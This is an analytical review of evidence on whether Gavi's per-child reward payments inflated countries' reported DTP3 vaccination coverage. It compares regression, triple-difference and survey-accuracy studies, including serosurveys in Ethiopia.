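In January 2009, Gavi published a much lower estimate. Working with WHO, it had found only eight countries that might have been overpaid, by a total of $30 million to $40 million. Its calculation differed from that of Lim and colleagues at almost every step.

| | Lim and colleagues | Gavi |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for the reports | Survey-based trends | WHO/UNICEF estimates |
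| Payments counted | Initial grants and rewards | Rewards only |
| Countries with a difference in payments | All 51, added together | 8 |
| Period | Up to 2006 | 2002–2006 |
| Overpayment | $140 million ($105–175 million) | $30–40 million |

Gavi had a good case on the payments, because a false report could not have increased a country's initial grant. Roll-Hansen and colleagues agree that Lim and colleagues should have separated initial grants from rewards. Some countries in the study, such as Cambodia, had never received a reward. But this objection concerns only the payments and does not change the gap of 6.5 million children.

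The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. WHO and UNICEF use both surveys and the countries' own reports, so their estimates tend to be closer to the reports. According to Roll-Hansen and colleagues, the WHO/UNICEF estimates imply 9.5 million additional children immunized, which is above the top of the range Lim and colleagues gave. That is 4.4 million fewer than the countries reported, or $88 million at $20 per child. Changing the benchmark therefore explains roughly $40 million of the disagreement, and most of the rest comes from which payments and countries Gavi included.

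Gavi first set aside 35 of the 51 countries because their reports were close to the WHO/UNICEF estimates, they had received no rewards, or their reports fell within the IHME study's confidence intervals. The interval test was generous, because an interval as wide as Sudan's would include almost any report. Using the intervals also fits badly with Gavi's complaint, in the same statement, that the study "did not take into account uncertainty in the statistical models". Roll-Hansen and colleagues reject that complaint, since the study gave intervals for both the number of children and the amount of money.

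Of the other 16 countries, three had earned about $1.5 million less than they would have under the WHO/UNICEF estimates. One had matched the estimate at the time, which WHO and UNICEF later revised downwards. Gavi had overpaid eight and was still examining the last four. One country, which Gavi did not name, accounted for about $33 million of the possible overpayment, and Gavi had paid only half of that.

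Gavi described the $30 million to $40 million as just over 1% of everything it had ever disbursed, but most of that total was not for ISS. The same sum is 10% to 14% of the $290 million in the IHME study.

Neither total is a good measure of what Gavi lost. The $140 million is too high because it includes grants that did not depend on reported results. The $30 million to $40 million is probably too low as a measure of over-reporting, because Gavi used a benchmark that partly follows the reports and had not finished its work on four countries. Gavi said it had found no misuse of the money, and in a March 2009 update it said it had made every payment according to the scheme's rules. Gavi could have followed those rules and still overpaid by a large amount, because they based payments on the number of children reported as immunized.

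In *Global initiatives in universal childhood immunisation* (2008), a commentary that *The Lancet* published beside the study, the Johns Hopkins health researcher David Bishai called the pattern of results "suggestive, but not conclusive". He worried that an "inquisition" would take vaccination staff away from their work, and he wanted researchers to find out why the surveys and the reports disagreed. Gavi quoted that advice in its first reply, which also suggested that surveys give low figures because they rely on mothers' memories. In *Measurement of immunisation coverage*, a letter on behalf of WHO and UNICEF, Burton, Neil and colleagues (2009) welcomed the study and agreed that countries should periodically check their reports against surveys, but the two agencies stood by their own estimates. When Gavi lifted its suspension of most ISS payments that spring, the researchers who did the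 study told *Development Today* that Gavi had still not addressed their key finding.

### Looking for reasons in four countries

Roll-Hansen and colleagues judged the difference between reports and surveys to be real. They thought it might be even larger than Lim and colleagues had estimated, because surveys that interview mothers miss orphans and children living with single fathers, whom clinics may also find hard to reach. In July and August 2009 the Norwegian team spent one to two weeks each in Uganda, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia to find out how the reports went wrong.

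Some of the problems found in clinics would lead staff to report doses they had not given. In Mozambique, staff at some clinics collected the cards of all the waiting children and tallied them before a nurse had seen anyone, so they counted children who did not need a dose that day. Others filled in the tally sheet from memory at the end of the month. Many clinics ran their freezers on gas, and vaccine spoiled when gas deliveries were late. Staff might then hide the waste by reporting vaccinations that had not taken place.

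Other errors involved real doses. In Malawi, where vaccination is free, mothers often crossed the border from Mozambique to have their children vaccinated. The six Malawian districts with the largest gaps between clinic reports and a 2006 survey all border Mozambique. Clinics had vaccinated those children, but a survey of Malawian households did not include them. Staff also repeated doses when a family had lost the child's record, which used up another vial and added another tally mark without vaccinating another child.

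Some population figures were also badly wrong. When the team recalculated coverage in Maputo, Mozambique's capital, using infant numbers from a new census, it rose from 66% to 120%, which widened the gap with the surveys.

The team attributed most of the problems to too few staff, too little training and a poor understanding of why the figures mattered. They based this on short visits, mainly on interviews with health workers and officials, who would have found it easier to admit a shortage of staff than invented doses. Overwork is also a better explanation for reports being wrong than for their being too high. A tired midwife should forget to mark a dose about as often as she marks one too many, yet the reports showed a larger increase than the surveys in 43 of the 51 countries.

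## Did the payments cause the gap?

Most of the faults that Roll-Hansen and colleagues found in clinics can occur without any reward. Staff who fill in a month of tally marks from memory would do so whether or not Gavi was paying. To find out whether the $20 payments made the reports worse, researchers have to predict where and when the gap would have grown if the money were responsible, then check whether it did.

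### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Reports before Gavi | When the gap should widen | Vaccines affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration for payment | No special reason to be high | After a country joins ISS | DTP3 more than the rest |
| Pressure to meet targets | High wherever managers enforce targets | As a target date approaches | Any vaccine with a target |
| Poor records | Some too high, some too low | When record-keeping gets worse | All, about equally |
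| Bad population estimates | Too high where the estimate misses infants | As a census ages | All that share the estimate |

Exaggeration for payment leads to the most specific prediction, because DTP3 was the only vaccine that earned money. A ministry that understood the rules would also have had a reason to keep its baseline low, since Gavi paid for the rise above it. Pressure to meet targets can produce the same false tally marks, but in any year and for any vaccine a manager is watching. These two explanations are hard to tell apart under ISS because a ministry that joined had both a payment to earn and a reason to watch DTP3 more closely.

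A study compared the numbers of births and surviving infants that countries in eastern and southern Africa used from 2000 to 2013 with United Nations figures (abstract reposted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2016). The countries' numbers tended to be too low, which raised their reported coverage, but the differences shrank over the period. If population estimates had been the main cause of the coverage gap, it should have narrowed in that region while ISS was running.

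Poor records alone should push some reports up and others down. The Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008), a commentary from a Washington research institute, notes the eight ISS countries that reported a smaller rise than the surveys showed, which a "clever, greedy bureaucrat" would not have done. It suggests that officials may have been well-meaning but short of resources, or that both the reported and survey figures may contain very large errors.

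Random error doesn't explain the overall count well, though. At least 39 of the 51 countries reported a larger rise than the surveys showed. If each country had been equally likely to overstate or understate its rise, the chance of 39 or more overstating it would be about one in 10,000. Something pushed most of the figures the same way, but it need not have been the payments, because surveys that miss doses would make the reported rise look too large in every country.

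### Over-reporting before Gavi

Governments were over-reporting well before Gavi existed. In the mid-1980s UNICEF and WHO led the Universal Childhood Immunization campaign, which aimed to vaccinate 80% of the world's infants by 1990. Donors helped pay for vaccines and equipment but did not pay governments for each child reported. In 1991 the two agencies announced that the world had reached the target.

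The surveys do not support that announcement. Lim and colleagues estimated that DTP3 coverage in 1990 was 65%, with an upper limit of 68%, and found substantial differences between official reports and surveys during the campaign. Like the midwives in Cuamba, health workers all over the world had a target to reach and superiors who wanted to hear that they had reached it. The survey comparison by Murray, Shengelia and colleagues, which ended in 2000, also found that reported coverage was well above surveyed coverage.

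The payments therefore cannot explain the whole gap. They could still have widened it, and arithmetic suggests that the gap did widen. Suppose a country always reports 20% too many vaccinated children. If it vaccinates 600,000 in its baseline year and 650,000 in a later year, it reports 720,000 and 780,000. Its reported increase is 60,000 instead of 50,000, which is also 20% too high. The ISS countries together reported an increase of 13.9 million children, 88% more than the 7.4 million in the surveys. Constant over-reporting would have produced that difference only if the reports had been 88% too high from the start, which would have put many countries far above 100% coverage.

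If the survey estimates are roughly right, over-reporting grew after the baseline years. Countries may have exaggerated coverage to get paid, but other changes in poor countries after 2000 could also explain the growth.

### Countries that joined and countries that did not

Lim and colleagues tried to separate ISS from these other changes with a panel regression, which follows many countries over many years. A regression of this kind has the form

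gap(c, t) = country effect(c) + year effect(t) + δ × ISS(c, t) + error

The gap is reported coverage minus survey coverage in country *c* and year *t*, and ISS measures whether the country took part that year. The country effect accounts for anything constant about a country, such as habitually careless record-keeping, and the year effect accounts for anything that affects all countries at once. The coefficient δ is the part of the gap associated with ISS.

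Suppose one country's gap was 10 percentage points before it joined ISS and 18 points afterwards, while the gap in a country that never joined went from 6 to 9 points over the same years. The first country's gap grew by 8 points and the second's by 3, so δ would be 5 points. The first country's larger starting gap does not affect δ.

They found that ISS significantly increased the gap. The University of Washington went further in its press release, saying that the programme "leads to over-reporting in two out of three countries". The regression does not support that wording, because it estimates an average effect, and some of the countries that over-reported would have done so anyway, as many did in 1990.

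Year effects also remove only the changes that all countries share. The Center for Global Development has found that countries became increasingly over-optimistic about their vaccination rates over several decades, especially the poorest, which were the countries Gavi paid. If their reports were already drifting upwards faster than those of richer countries, the regression estimate for ISS would include some of that drift.

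Countries that joined ISS also faced changes other than the reward. Many began receiving free vaccines from Gavi at about the same time, and they knew that auditors would come. A ministry preparing for an audit might start collecting monthly forms from clinics that had never sent them in. Reported coverage would then rise, and the gap with the surveys would grow, even if none of the entries were false.

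The estimates for years without a survey could also bias the result in either direction. They may miss a recent rise in coverage, so the gap would seem to widen in the years when the payments were raising coverage. But they also draw on the administrative figure, which brings them closer to the reports and makes the gap look smaller. Nobody has shown which error is larger. The Center for Global Development's 2008 commentary criticized the method's complexity and asked whether the same conclusion would follow from "simply comparing the actual observed numbers".

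### A vaccine that earned no money

Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, came closer to doing that. They compared 91 DHS surveys from 41 African countries, some from before 2000 and some from after, with what each country had reported. They added a comparison with measles vaccine. Clinics record it on the same kinds of forms as DTP3, and ministries divide the doses of both by the same estimate of surviving infants, but Gavi paid no reward for measles vaccine.

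The method consists of three subtractions. The figures below are invented.

| | Before 2000 | After 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTP3, reported | 68% | 80% | +12 |
| DTP3, survey | 63% | 69% | +6 |
| **DTP3 gap** | 5 | 11 | +6 |
| Measles, reported | 70% | 78% | +8 |
| Measles, survey | 61% | 67% | +6 |
| **Measles gap** | 9 | 11 | +2 |

The gap for each vaccine is its reported coverage minus its survey coverage. Between the earlier and later periods, the gap grew by 6 points for DTP3 and 2 points for measles, a difference of 4 points. Economists call this calculation a triple difference. A worse population estimate or a ministry that started collecting missing forms would have raised both gaps, so neither can account for much of the 4-point difference.

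Sandefur and Glassman conclude that governments misreported to donors in response to the payments. The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, a summary of their work, reports that this led to a 5% overestimate of DTP3 coverage across the 41 countries.

That looks small beside the gaps in Niger or Mali, but it has a much larger effect on the increase that Gavi paid for. If the number of vaccinated children in a country rose from 600,000 to 650,000, and the country overstated only the later figure by 5%, it would report an increase 65% too high. A bias of this size could therefore explain much of the overpayment but only a small part of the total gap between reports and surveys.

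The comparison with measles removes more rival explanations than any other test of the payments, but it is also the most fragile part of the study. The 91 surveys cover 41 countries, an average of about two each, and where a country has surveys from only one side of 2000, there is little evidence of how its gap changed. Each subtraction also combines the errors in the figures used. An effect of a few points is about the size of the errors in a single national survey, so the result depends on averaging over many countries.

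The year 2000 is also an early dividing line. Gavi paid its first rewards in the third year of a country's support, so some surveys after 2000 cover children born before the country could have earned money from a false report. Including these surveys makes the effect look smaller than it was.

Measles vaccination also changed in those years. In 2001 international agencies set up the Measles Initiative, which paid for mass campaigns. When a survey interviewer asks about measles vaccine, a mother may count a campaign dose that the clinic's routine reports leave out. Survey coverage of measles would then rise faster than reported coverage. The measles gap would shrink for reasons unrelated to honesty, and DTP3 reports would look more inflated by comparison.

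Another weakness is that false entries may have spread from DTP3 to other vaccines. An infant who comes for a third dose of DTP usually gets polio vaccine at the same visit, so a health worker who invents the visit is likely to record both. Infants get measles vaccine months later, which makes it a better comparison than polio. But if managers who wanted better DTP3 figures led staff to inflate every tally, including measles, this comparison would also understate the effect of the money.

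Even a perfect comparison with measles could not separate the effect of the payment from the effect of the attention DTP3 received. Donors and agencies judged a country's services by its DTP3 figure, so a ministry might have exaggerated it mainly for the sake of its reputation rather than for the $20.

A second case from Sandefur and Glassman makes it more plausible that the payments caused the gap. In Kenya and Rwanda, reported school enrolment moved away from survey estimates when governments stopped relying on fees from parents and began paying schools a grant per pupil. In a larger sample of African countries, the gap between reported and surveyed enrolment was 2.4 percentage points before governments abolished fees and grew by about 10 points afterwards. Across 46 surveys in 21 countries, reported enrolment rose about a third faster than surveyed enrolment. Sandefur and Glassman found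 no such bias outside Africa.

In the schools, headteachers had a reason to exaggerate, and their figures misled national governments. The paper presents vaccination as the opposite case, in which governments misled donors. The national figures don't show who inflated them, because a false dose looks the same in the total wherever it was added. Auditors in 2002 and 2003 found that 40% of clinics had reported more doses than they could document, so some of the excess came from below the ministry. Governments may have received inflated figures and had little reason to question them.

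### Vaccines compared after 2009

Dolan and MacNeil (2017) reached a different result in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage to other vaccine antigens*. They compared reported and survey coverage for several vaccines among children born between 2009 and 2013. Reported coverage was higher than survey coverage for all the vaccines, and DTP3 coverage was no more inflated than the others.

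This is good evidence that the payments were not the main reason for the gap in those years. If they had been, the vaccines that earned no money should have had much smaller gaps. Causes that affect every vaccine, such as targets, low population estimates and missing tally sheets, should produce equal gaps.

Dolan and MacNeil's study is weaker evidence about the early effects of ISS. The children in it were born after Lim and colleagues had published their study and after Gavi had suspended and resumed its payments, when ministries had reason to expect closer scrutiny of DTP3. Dolan and MacNeil also measured the gap in one period, whereas Sandefur and Glassman measured how it changed. In the invented table above, both vaccines have a gap of 11 points after 2000. A researcher with only the later figures would find DTP3 no more inflated than measles, although the DTP3 gap had grown by 4 points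 more than the measles gap.

Dolan and MacNeil also counted only doses that interviewers could confirm from a vaccination card. This avoids relying on a mother's memory, but it leaves out children who had the vaccine and lost the card. If 30 children in 100 have no card and the researchers treat them as unvaccinated, confirmed coverage cannot exceed 70% for any vaccine. A ministry that correctly reports 90% coverage for every vaccine would then appear to overstate each by at least 20 points. Gaps that large, unrelated to reporting, would make a difference of 3 or 4 points between vaccines hard to see.

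The two studies are consistent with each other if the payments modestly inflated reported DTP3 coverage, adding to a larger gap that had other causes. They do not prove this explanation, since they cover different countries and years and treat the surveys differently.

### Did more children get vaccinated?

An early Center for Global Development comment on Lim and colleagues' study warned that readers might take it as evidence against performance incentives in general. A reward can produce both false reports and real vaccinations, and the surveys showed 7.4 million additional children vaccinated in the ISS countries. But some of those children would have been vaccinated anyway, so researchers have tried to estimate what would have happened without ISS.

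In an early study, *Effect of the Global Alliance for Vaccines and Immunisation*, Lu, Michaud, Murray and colleagues (2006) used data from 1995 to 2004 and found that Gavi's money raised DTP3 coverage in countries that had started at 65% or below. Chee and colleagues also credited the money with raising coverage in their 2007 evaluation of ISS.

Later researchers have not found this approach reliable. According to *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2015), Hulls and colleagues added more years of data to the Lu model in 2010 and found nearly the reverse pattern, with no effect below 65% coverage and a significant one between 65% and 80%. Dykstra and colleagues also object that almost every country with very low coverage was eligible for Gavi's support. The model therefore compares countries that received money with eligible countries that did not,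 and the two groups probably differed in other ways.

ISS makes the problem worse, because countries that reported a rise received more money. Money and reported coverage would rise together even if the money paid for no vaccinations.

Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon (2019), in *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?*, avoided this by ignoring how much each country received. They compared 51 countries that were eligible for Gavi's support throughout with 37 lower-middle-income countries that never were, from 1995 to 2016. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in coverage in the never-eligible countries from the change in the eligible ones. This works only if coverage in the two groups would have moved in parallel without Gavi's support, and they found no significant difference between the groups' trends in the late 1990s.

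Using WHO/UNICEF estimates, the researchers found that eligibility raised DTP3 coverage by 12.0 percentage points, from an average of about 71% in the late 1990s. Because ISS might have inflated the estimated increase, they repeated the analysis with DHS data.

| Estimated effect of eligibility, in percentage points (95% interval) | WHO/UNICEF estimates | DHS surveys |
|---|---|---|
| DTP vaccine | 12.0 (6.6 to 17.5) | 8.2 (2.5 to 14.0) |
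| Measles vaccine | 8.8 (3.6 to 14.0) | 11.2 (5.2 to 17.2) |

Jaupart and colleagues take the survey results as evidence that misreporting does not explain their main finding. That is fair on whether there was any real gain, since the surveys' interval for DTP excludes zero. The share of children with no vaccinations also fell by 5.1 points.

The table also helps show whether governments exaggerated coverage, although the researchers do not use it this way. The gain was 3.2 points larger for DTP than for measles on WHO/UNICEF estimates, but 2.9 points smaller in the surveys. DTP, the rewarded vaccine, therefore did better only in figures that partly follow the governments' reports, as we would expect if governments exaggerated coverage to get paid. The intervals are wide enough that chance could have produced this pattern, and campaign doses may have raised measles coverage in the surveys.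 Still, the pattern agrees with Sandefur and Glassman's result and comes from a different comparison group.

The 12-point estimate is probably too high for another reason. The countries eligible for Gavi's support started with lower coverage, so they had more room to improve. When Jaupart and colleagues left out countries whose coverage had been below 60%, the effect fell to 7.2 points. It was 6.8 points when they adjusted for schooling, urbanization and political rights, and 9.2 points when they added the 20 countries that had lost their eligibility. These estimates are all still clearly positive, but they use WHO/UNICEF figures, so they may be inflated too.

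Dykstra and colleagues estimated that Gavi's effect on coverage was close to zero. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. In its first phase Gavi supported only countries with an income of $1,000 or less per person in 1998. Ukraine, at $980, qualified, while the Philippines, at $1,050, did not. Countries so close in income should have had similar coverage without Gavi, so a jump in coverage at the cut-off would be Gavi's effect. They found no difference at the cut-off before Gavi began, and countries just below it were more likely to receive aid by over 60 percentage points.

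The estimated effect was "almost precisely zero" for DTP, and also for hepatitis B and measles, though Gavi gave measles little support at first. The researchers used WHO/UNICEF estimates and point out that any exaggeration caused by ISS would have made Gavi look better. This makes the finding of no effect harder to dismiss.

Free DTP vaccine may have made little difference to these countries. It cost about $0.10 a child in 2001, and governments had been buying it for years. If Gavi supplied enough for every infant, a country that kept buying its own would have had more doses than it needed, so governments spent the money elsewhere.

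This explanation applies less well to ISS, which gave governments cash for services instead of vaccine they already had. The study also covers only countries near the income limit, where services were better and coverage higher than in most ISS countries. Gavi's first-phase rules reserved ISS for countries with DTP coverage below 80%, though Dykstra and colleagues found that this rule did little to predict which countries received aid. They say that Gavi may have had a large effect in the poorest countries.

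Jaupart and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the small number of countries near the cut-off, which makes a real effect hard to detect. When they applied their own method to countries chosen the way Dykstra and colleagues chose theirs, they found a significant effect about half the size of their main estimate. For DTP, that would be a gain of about 6 points instead of 12.

A third group of estimates compares vaccines within the same country. Shastry and Tortorice (2021), in *Effective Foreign Aid*, illustrate the method with Senegal, which received Gavi's support for a measles-rubella vaccine from 2013. Between 2011 and 2015, Senegal's coverage rose by 5.6 percentage points for measles and 1.8 points for BCG, which Gavi did not fund. In Niger, which had no such support for measles, coverage of both vaccines rose by 7.4 points. The estimated effect is the 3.8-point difference between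 the two vaccines in Senegal minus the zero difference in Niger.

Across many such comparisons, Gavi's support for a vaccine raised its coverage by an average of 3 percentage points. The effect was 10 to 20 points for two newer vaccines, pneumococcal and rotavirus, so it must have been smaller than average for older vaccines such as DTP.

This method is a poor test of ISS, however, because it compares vaccines within the same country, which cancels out anything that helps all of them. Money for nurses, fuel and outreach helps a clinic give every vaccine. If ISS had worked well, coverage of vaccines that Gavi did not fund should have risen too. Shastry and Tortorice find such a rise, but it could have happened for many other reasons.

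The evidence closest to ISS comes from Jaupart and colleagues, who split Gavi's spending into general support for immunization systems, which includes ISS, and support for particular vaccines. They found that general support had the larger effect on coverage per dollar. They attribute this in good part to Gavi's much larger spending on vaccines, which spread the effect over more dollars. But they related coverage to the amount of money received, and under ISS a government could raise that amount by reporting more immunized children.

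## How accurate are the household surveys?

Every estimate of how far governments over-reported under ISS uses household surveys as the benchmark. If the surveys miss children who have had the vaccine, part of the gap is an error in the surveys, and Gavi overpaid by less than Lim and colleagues calculated. Gavi raised this objection in its first reply, and Ruth Levine developed it in the Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008). She argued that some mothers forget a dose and some health workers record injections they did not give, so the truth usually lies between the survey and official figures. She still thought the official statistics were too optimistic.

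### The interview

Like the interviewers in Techiman, DHS and MICS interviewers copy the vaccination card if there is one and otherwise rely on the respondent's memory. DHS interviewers question women aged 15 to 49 about their own children, while MICS interviewers question each child's main caregiver, so a MICS can include orphans.

Mothers could answer survey questions about vaccination more easily in the 1980s. An infant then received DTP injections in the thigh and polio drops together at three visits, so a mother only had to remember how many times this had happened. According to *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, the schedule WHO recommended in 2012 could add a pneumococcal injection and a second set of drops at the same visits. The questions also come in the middle of a long interview, since the DHS questionnaire for women has about 70 pages.

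Some surveys use clinic registers as a third source. When a family has no card, the interviewer goes to the nearest clinic to look for the child's record, as in Ethiopia's 2016 and 2019 DHS.

Dansereau, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of the agreement of recall, home-based records, facility records*, point out that DHS and MICS forms usually have no "I don't know" box for a mother who can't remember how many doses her child received. The interviewer has to enter a number, and nobody can later tell which numbers were guesses. They cite evidence that the treatment of "don't know" answers can change a coverage estimate by nearly 20 percentage points.

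### Lost cards

Many families can't produce a vaccination card. *Routine vaccination coverage in low- and middle-income countries* (Tao, Petzold and Forsberg, 2013) covers 175 DHS surveys from 1986 to 2009, in which the share of households with cards ranged from 4% to 94%, with a median of 60%. Card availability may have improved since. *Zero-dose children and the extended immunisation cascade* covers surveys in 43 countries from 2014 onwards, in which about one child in four had no card to inspect.

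Children without cards account for much of the disagreement between surveys. In a *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* by Cutts, Claquin and colleagues (2016), a table separates the children whose third dose was on a card from those whose mothers remembered it. It includes "EPI surveys", which follow a WHO design and ask only about vaccination. (EPI stands for Expanded Programme on Immunization.)

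| Survey | Third dose on card | Third dose from recall | DTP3 coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, EPI survey, 2010 | 25% | 43% | 68% |
| Nigeria, MICS, 2011 | 26% | 18% | 45% |
| Nigeria, DHS, 2013 | 22% | 16% | 38% |
| DR Congo, EPI survey, 2012 | 21% | 56% | 77% |
| DR Congo, DHS, 2013–14 | 24% | 36% | 60% |

The share of children with the dose on a card hardly changes within either country. Measured coverage in Nigeria fell by 30 points in three years almost entirely because fewer mothers reported the dose from memory. A real drop that large is unlikely to have affected only children without cards, so the way interviewers asked the question or chose households probably changed.

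### What mothers remember

Dansereau and colleagues collected 27 studies from low- and middle-income countries that compared at least two sources for the same children. Coverage estimated from recall was a median of 1 percentage point higher than coverage estimated from the cards, and 5 points higher than coverage estimated from clinic records. But individual results ranged from 43 points below the cards to 17 above, and from 29 points below clinic records to 34 above. An earlier review of 45 studies, only five of them from poorer countries, found that estimates from recall were a median of 8 points above those from the records of doctors and clinics.

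These averages combine vaccines that need one dose with vaccines that need three, so they are weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that surveys underestimate coverage because mothers forget. In the three studies where Dansereau and colleagues could compare DTP3 with other vaccines, recall put DTP3 coverage about 7, 14 and 45 points below the cards, a larger shortfall than for any other vaccine. In studies of several doses of the same vaccine, recall tends to be too high for the first dose and close to the record, or below it, by the third. Mothers know that their child has had injections, and may feel that they ought to say so, but they undercount them. Gavi's objection is therefore strongest for the third dose, which is the one it paid for.

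A 2024 comparison of 82 countries, *Inequalities in ownership and availability of home-based vaccination records*, supports the same conclusion. Among children whose cards the interviewers saw, fewer than 10% of those who had started the DTP series had not finished it. Among children who had never had a card, the figure was as high as 50%. Some of that difference must be real, because a family that never got a card probably lives far from a working clinic. But among children without cards who had started DTP, only about a quarter had missed the measles vaccine, which is given later. Forgotten DTP doses would produce this pattern, although measles campaigns could also explain part of it.

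Recent studies have found mothers' recall to be much more accurate. *Childhood Immunization in Ethiopia*, which compared recall with cards for 232 children, found recall generally accurate. *Uncovering and investigating reasons for inaccuracies in vaccine card records*, a 2026 study of 4,258 children with cards in one district of northern Nigeria, put coverage with the third pentavalent dose at 79.5% by recall and 79.4% by card. But such comparisons are only possible for families that have a card. Mothers who keep the card have probably read it, while surveys rely on the recall of mothers who have lost it or never had one.

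Pond and colleagues were able to check the answers of some mothers who had no vaccination card. In Ethiopia's 2012 EPI survey, interviewers found clinic records for 595 of these mothers' children. According to the records, 77.6% of the children had had the third dose, compared with 47.4% according to their mothers. This 30-point shortfall is probably larger than the one for cardless children in general, because children in a clinic register have usually had at least one vaccine. Many of the others have had none, so their mothers have no doses to forget.

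The 595 children were 16% of the sample, so relying on their mothers' memories instead of the register search would have lowered the survey's estimate of national coverage by only about 5 points.

### Chance, and a confidence interval

Even with perfect records, a survey would be uncertain because it covers only some of the country's children. For a sample of *n* children chosen individually at random, the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from sample to sample, is

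standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where *p* is the coverage found. Ethiopia's 2016 DHS found coverage of 53% among 2,004 children, which gives √(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 2,004), or 1.1 percentage points.

The survey did not choose children individually, though. Interviewers visit selected areas and question several households in each, because travelling to 2,004 scattered homes would cost too much. Children in the same area use the same clinic, so if one of them is unvaccinated, the others are more likely to be too. The twentieth child in a village therefore adds less information than the first. The standard error that the survey actually reported was 2.2 points, twice as large. Statisticians call the square of this ratio the design effect:

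design effect = (2.2 ÷ 1.1)² ≈ 4

A design effect of 4 means that the 2,004 children gave about as much information as 500 children chosen individually. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.3 points, on either side of the survey's result, from 48.7% to 57.3%. The clinics reported 96% coverage, almost 20 standard errors above that result, so chance can't explain the gap.

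Chance does limit how precisely a survey can measure coverage in smaller areas. *Socio-demographic factors associated with incomplete vaccination or non-vaccination among children*, a 2025 study of Sierra Leone, could estimate coverage from the country's DHS for five regions but not for its 16 districts.

The interval also reflects only sampling error. Nigeria's 2016–17 MICS estimated DTP3 coverage at 34% and its 2018 DHS at 57%, each with a standard error below 2 percentage points. Pond and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes much of the inconsistency to the weights the surveys gave to different states. Coverage is much lower in northern Nigeria than in the south, so giving the northern states more weight lowers the national estimate, even with the same interviews.

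### Households that interviewers miss

Errors in choosing households mostly push coverage estimates up. In the original EPI survey, the team went to the centre of a village, picked a direction at random, counted the houses along that line and chose one as a starting point. They then went from neighbour to neighbour until they had found seven children. Starting from the centre favours families near the clinic, and if nobody was home the team could try the next house. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH* notes that parents who work in the fields all day may miss both the interviewer and the vaccination session.

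DHS and MICS teams avoid this by listing all the households in an area and drawing some at random. They still depend on a list of areas from the last census. Nigeria's 2016–17 survey used the 2006 census, so it could miss settlements that had grown up since then, where coverage may be lower.

Interviewers also can't reach some areas safely. Wagai, Rhoda and colleagues (2021), in *Implementing WHO guidance on conducting and analysing vaccination coverage cluster surveys*, report that teams in the same survey could not visit 108 of the 2,810 selected areas. If these areas were of average size and none of their children had received the third dose, leaving them out raised the national estimate by only about 1 point. The error is much larger when fighting closes off a whole region. Cutts, Claquin and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring vaccination coverage*, found that conflict affected almost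 half of the countries with DTP3 coverage below 80%. Vaccinators tend to miss the same people interviewers do, so surveys in those countries will usually overstate coverage.

Deaths have the same effect, because unvaccinated children are more likely to die before the interview and a survey counts only living children. Forgotten doses are thus the main error that would support Gavi's objection, while missed areas, missed households and early deaths all weaken it.

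Interviewers may also invent answers, or whole interviews, to avoid long walks and long questionnaires. The reply by Cutts and colleagues lists some suspicious results. In one MICS, every child who had a first dose of DTP also had a third. In another country, surveys showed no fall in coverage even though the country had run out of the vaccine for seven months. Careless questioning could also produce these results, so neither proves fraud. Some survey teams now photograph the cards so that supervisors can check the dates, as in *Determinants of immunization in polio super high-risk union councils of Pakistan* (2024) and *The Malaria Vaccine Programme Evaluation in Kenya* (2026). Photographs make it harder to invent a card but don't help mothers remember vaccinations, so the Kenyan interviewers also showed them pictures of the vaccines due at each age.

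### Looking for antibodies

A blood test doesn't rely on memory or paperwork. Tetanus works well because the infection leaves no lasting immunity, so a toddler with tetanus antibodies has almost certainly had the vaccine. For most other vaccines, antibodies could also come from the disease itself.

*Immunization Coverage Surveys and Linked Biomarker Serosurveys in Three Regions in Ethiopia* (Travassos, Beyene and colleagues, 2016) compared blood samples with vaccination cards, clinic registers and mothers' memories in three districts in 2013. The results below are for children aged 12 to 23 months.

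| District | Administrative coverage, third dose | Survey coverage, third dose | Protective tetanus antibodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hintalo Wajerate | 90% | 87% | 93% |
| Arbegona | 80% | 41% | 60% |
| Assaieta | 85% | 35% | 53% |

In Arbegona and Assaieta, the antibody figure is well above the survey figure and well below the clinic reports, roughly where Levine expected true coverage to be. But antibodies don't show how many doses a child has had. Between 67% and 94% of toddlers with only two recorded doses had protective levels, depending on the district. So some of the children with antibodies had not had the third dose, and the survey may have been right not to count them.

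A low antibody figure can understate how many children were vaccinated, because heat or freezing can spoil a vaccine before the child gets it. In Arbegona only 80% of toddlers with three recorded doses had protective antibody levels. If 80% of all toddlers had received three doses, as the clinics reported, at least 64% of toddlers should have been protected. The researchers found 60%, with an interval of 54% to 66%, so the blood tests can't rule out the clinic figure there. In Assaieta the same calculation gives 77%, far above the 53% they found, so the clinic reports there were almost certainly too high.

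The blood tests support what other studies show about recall. In Arbegona, 129 toddlers had no card or clinic record. Only 9% of their mothers reported three doses, but 41% of the toddlers had protective antibodies. Some toddlers may have gained protection from one or two doses, which could explain part of the difference without any mistake by the mothers, but probably not all of it.

### Twenty years of disagreement in Ethiopia

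Ethiopia had eight national surveys between 2000 and 2019. Three times, it had a DHS and an EPI survey about a year apart, and each time the EPI survey found much higher coverage.

| Survey | Year measured | Children with a card or clinic record | Survey coverage | Administrative coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 DHS | 1999 | 27% | 21% | 40% |
| 2001 EPI survey | 2000 | 52% | 56% | 42% |
| 2005 DHS | 2004 | 37% | 32% | 66% |
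| 2006 EPI survey | 2005 | 60% | 66% | 69% |
| 2011 DHS | 2010 | 29% | 36% | 86% |
| 2012 EPI survey | 2011 | 63% | 60% | 87% |
| 2016 DHS | 2015 | 57% | 53% | 96% |
| 2019 DHS (short form) | 2017 | not reported | 61% | 96% |

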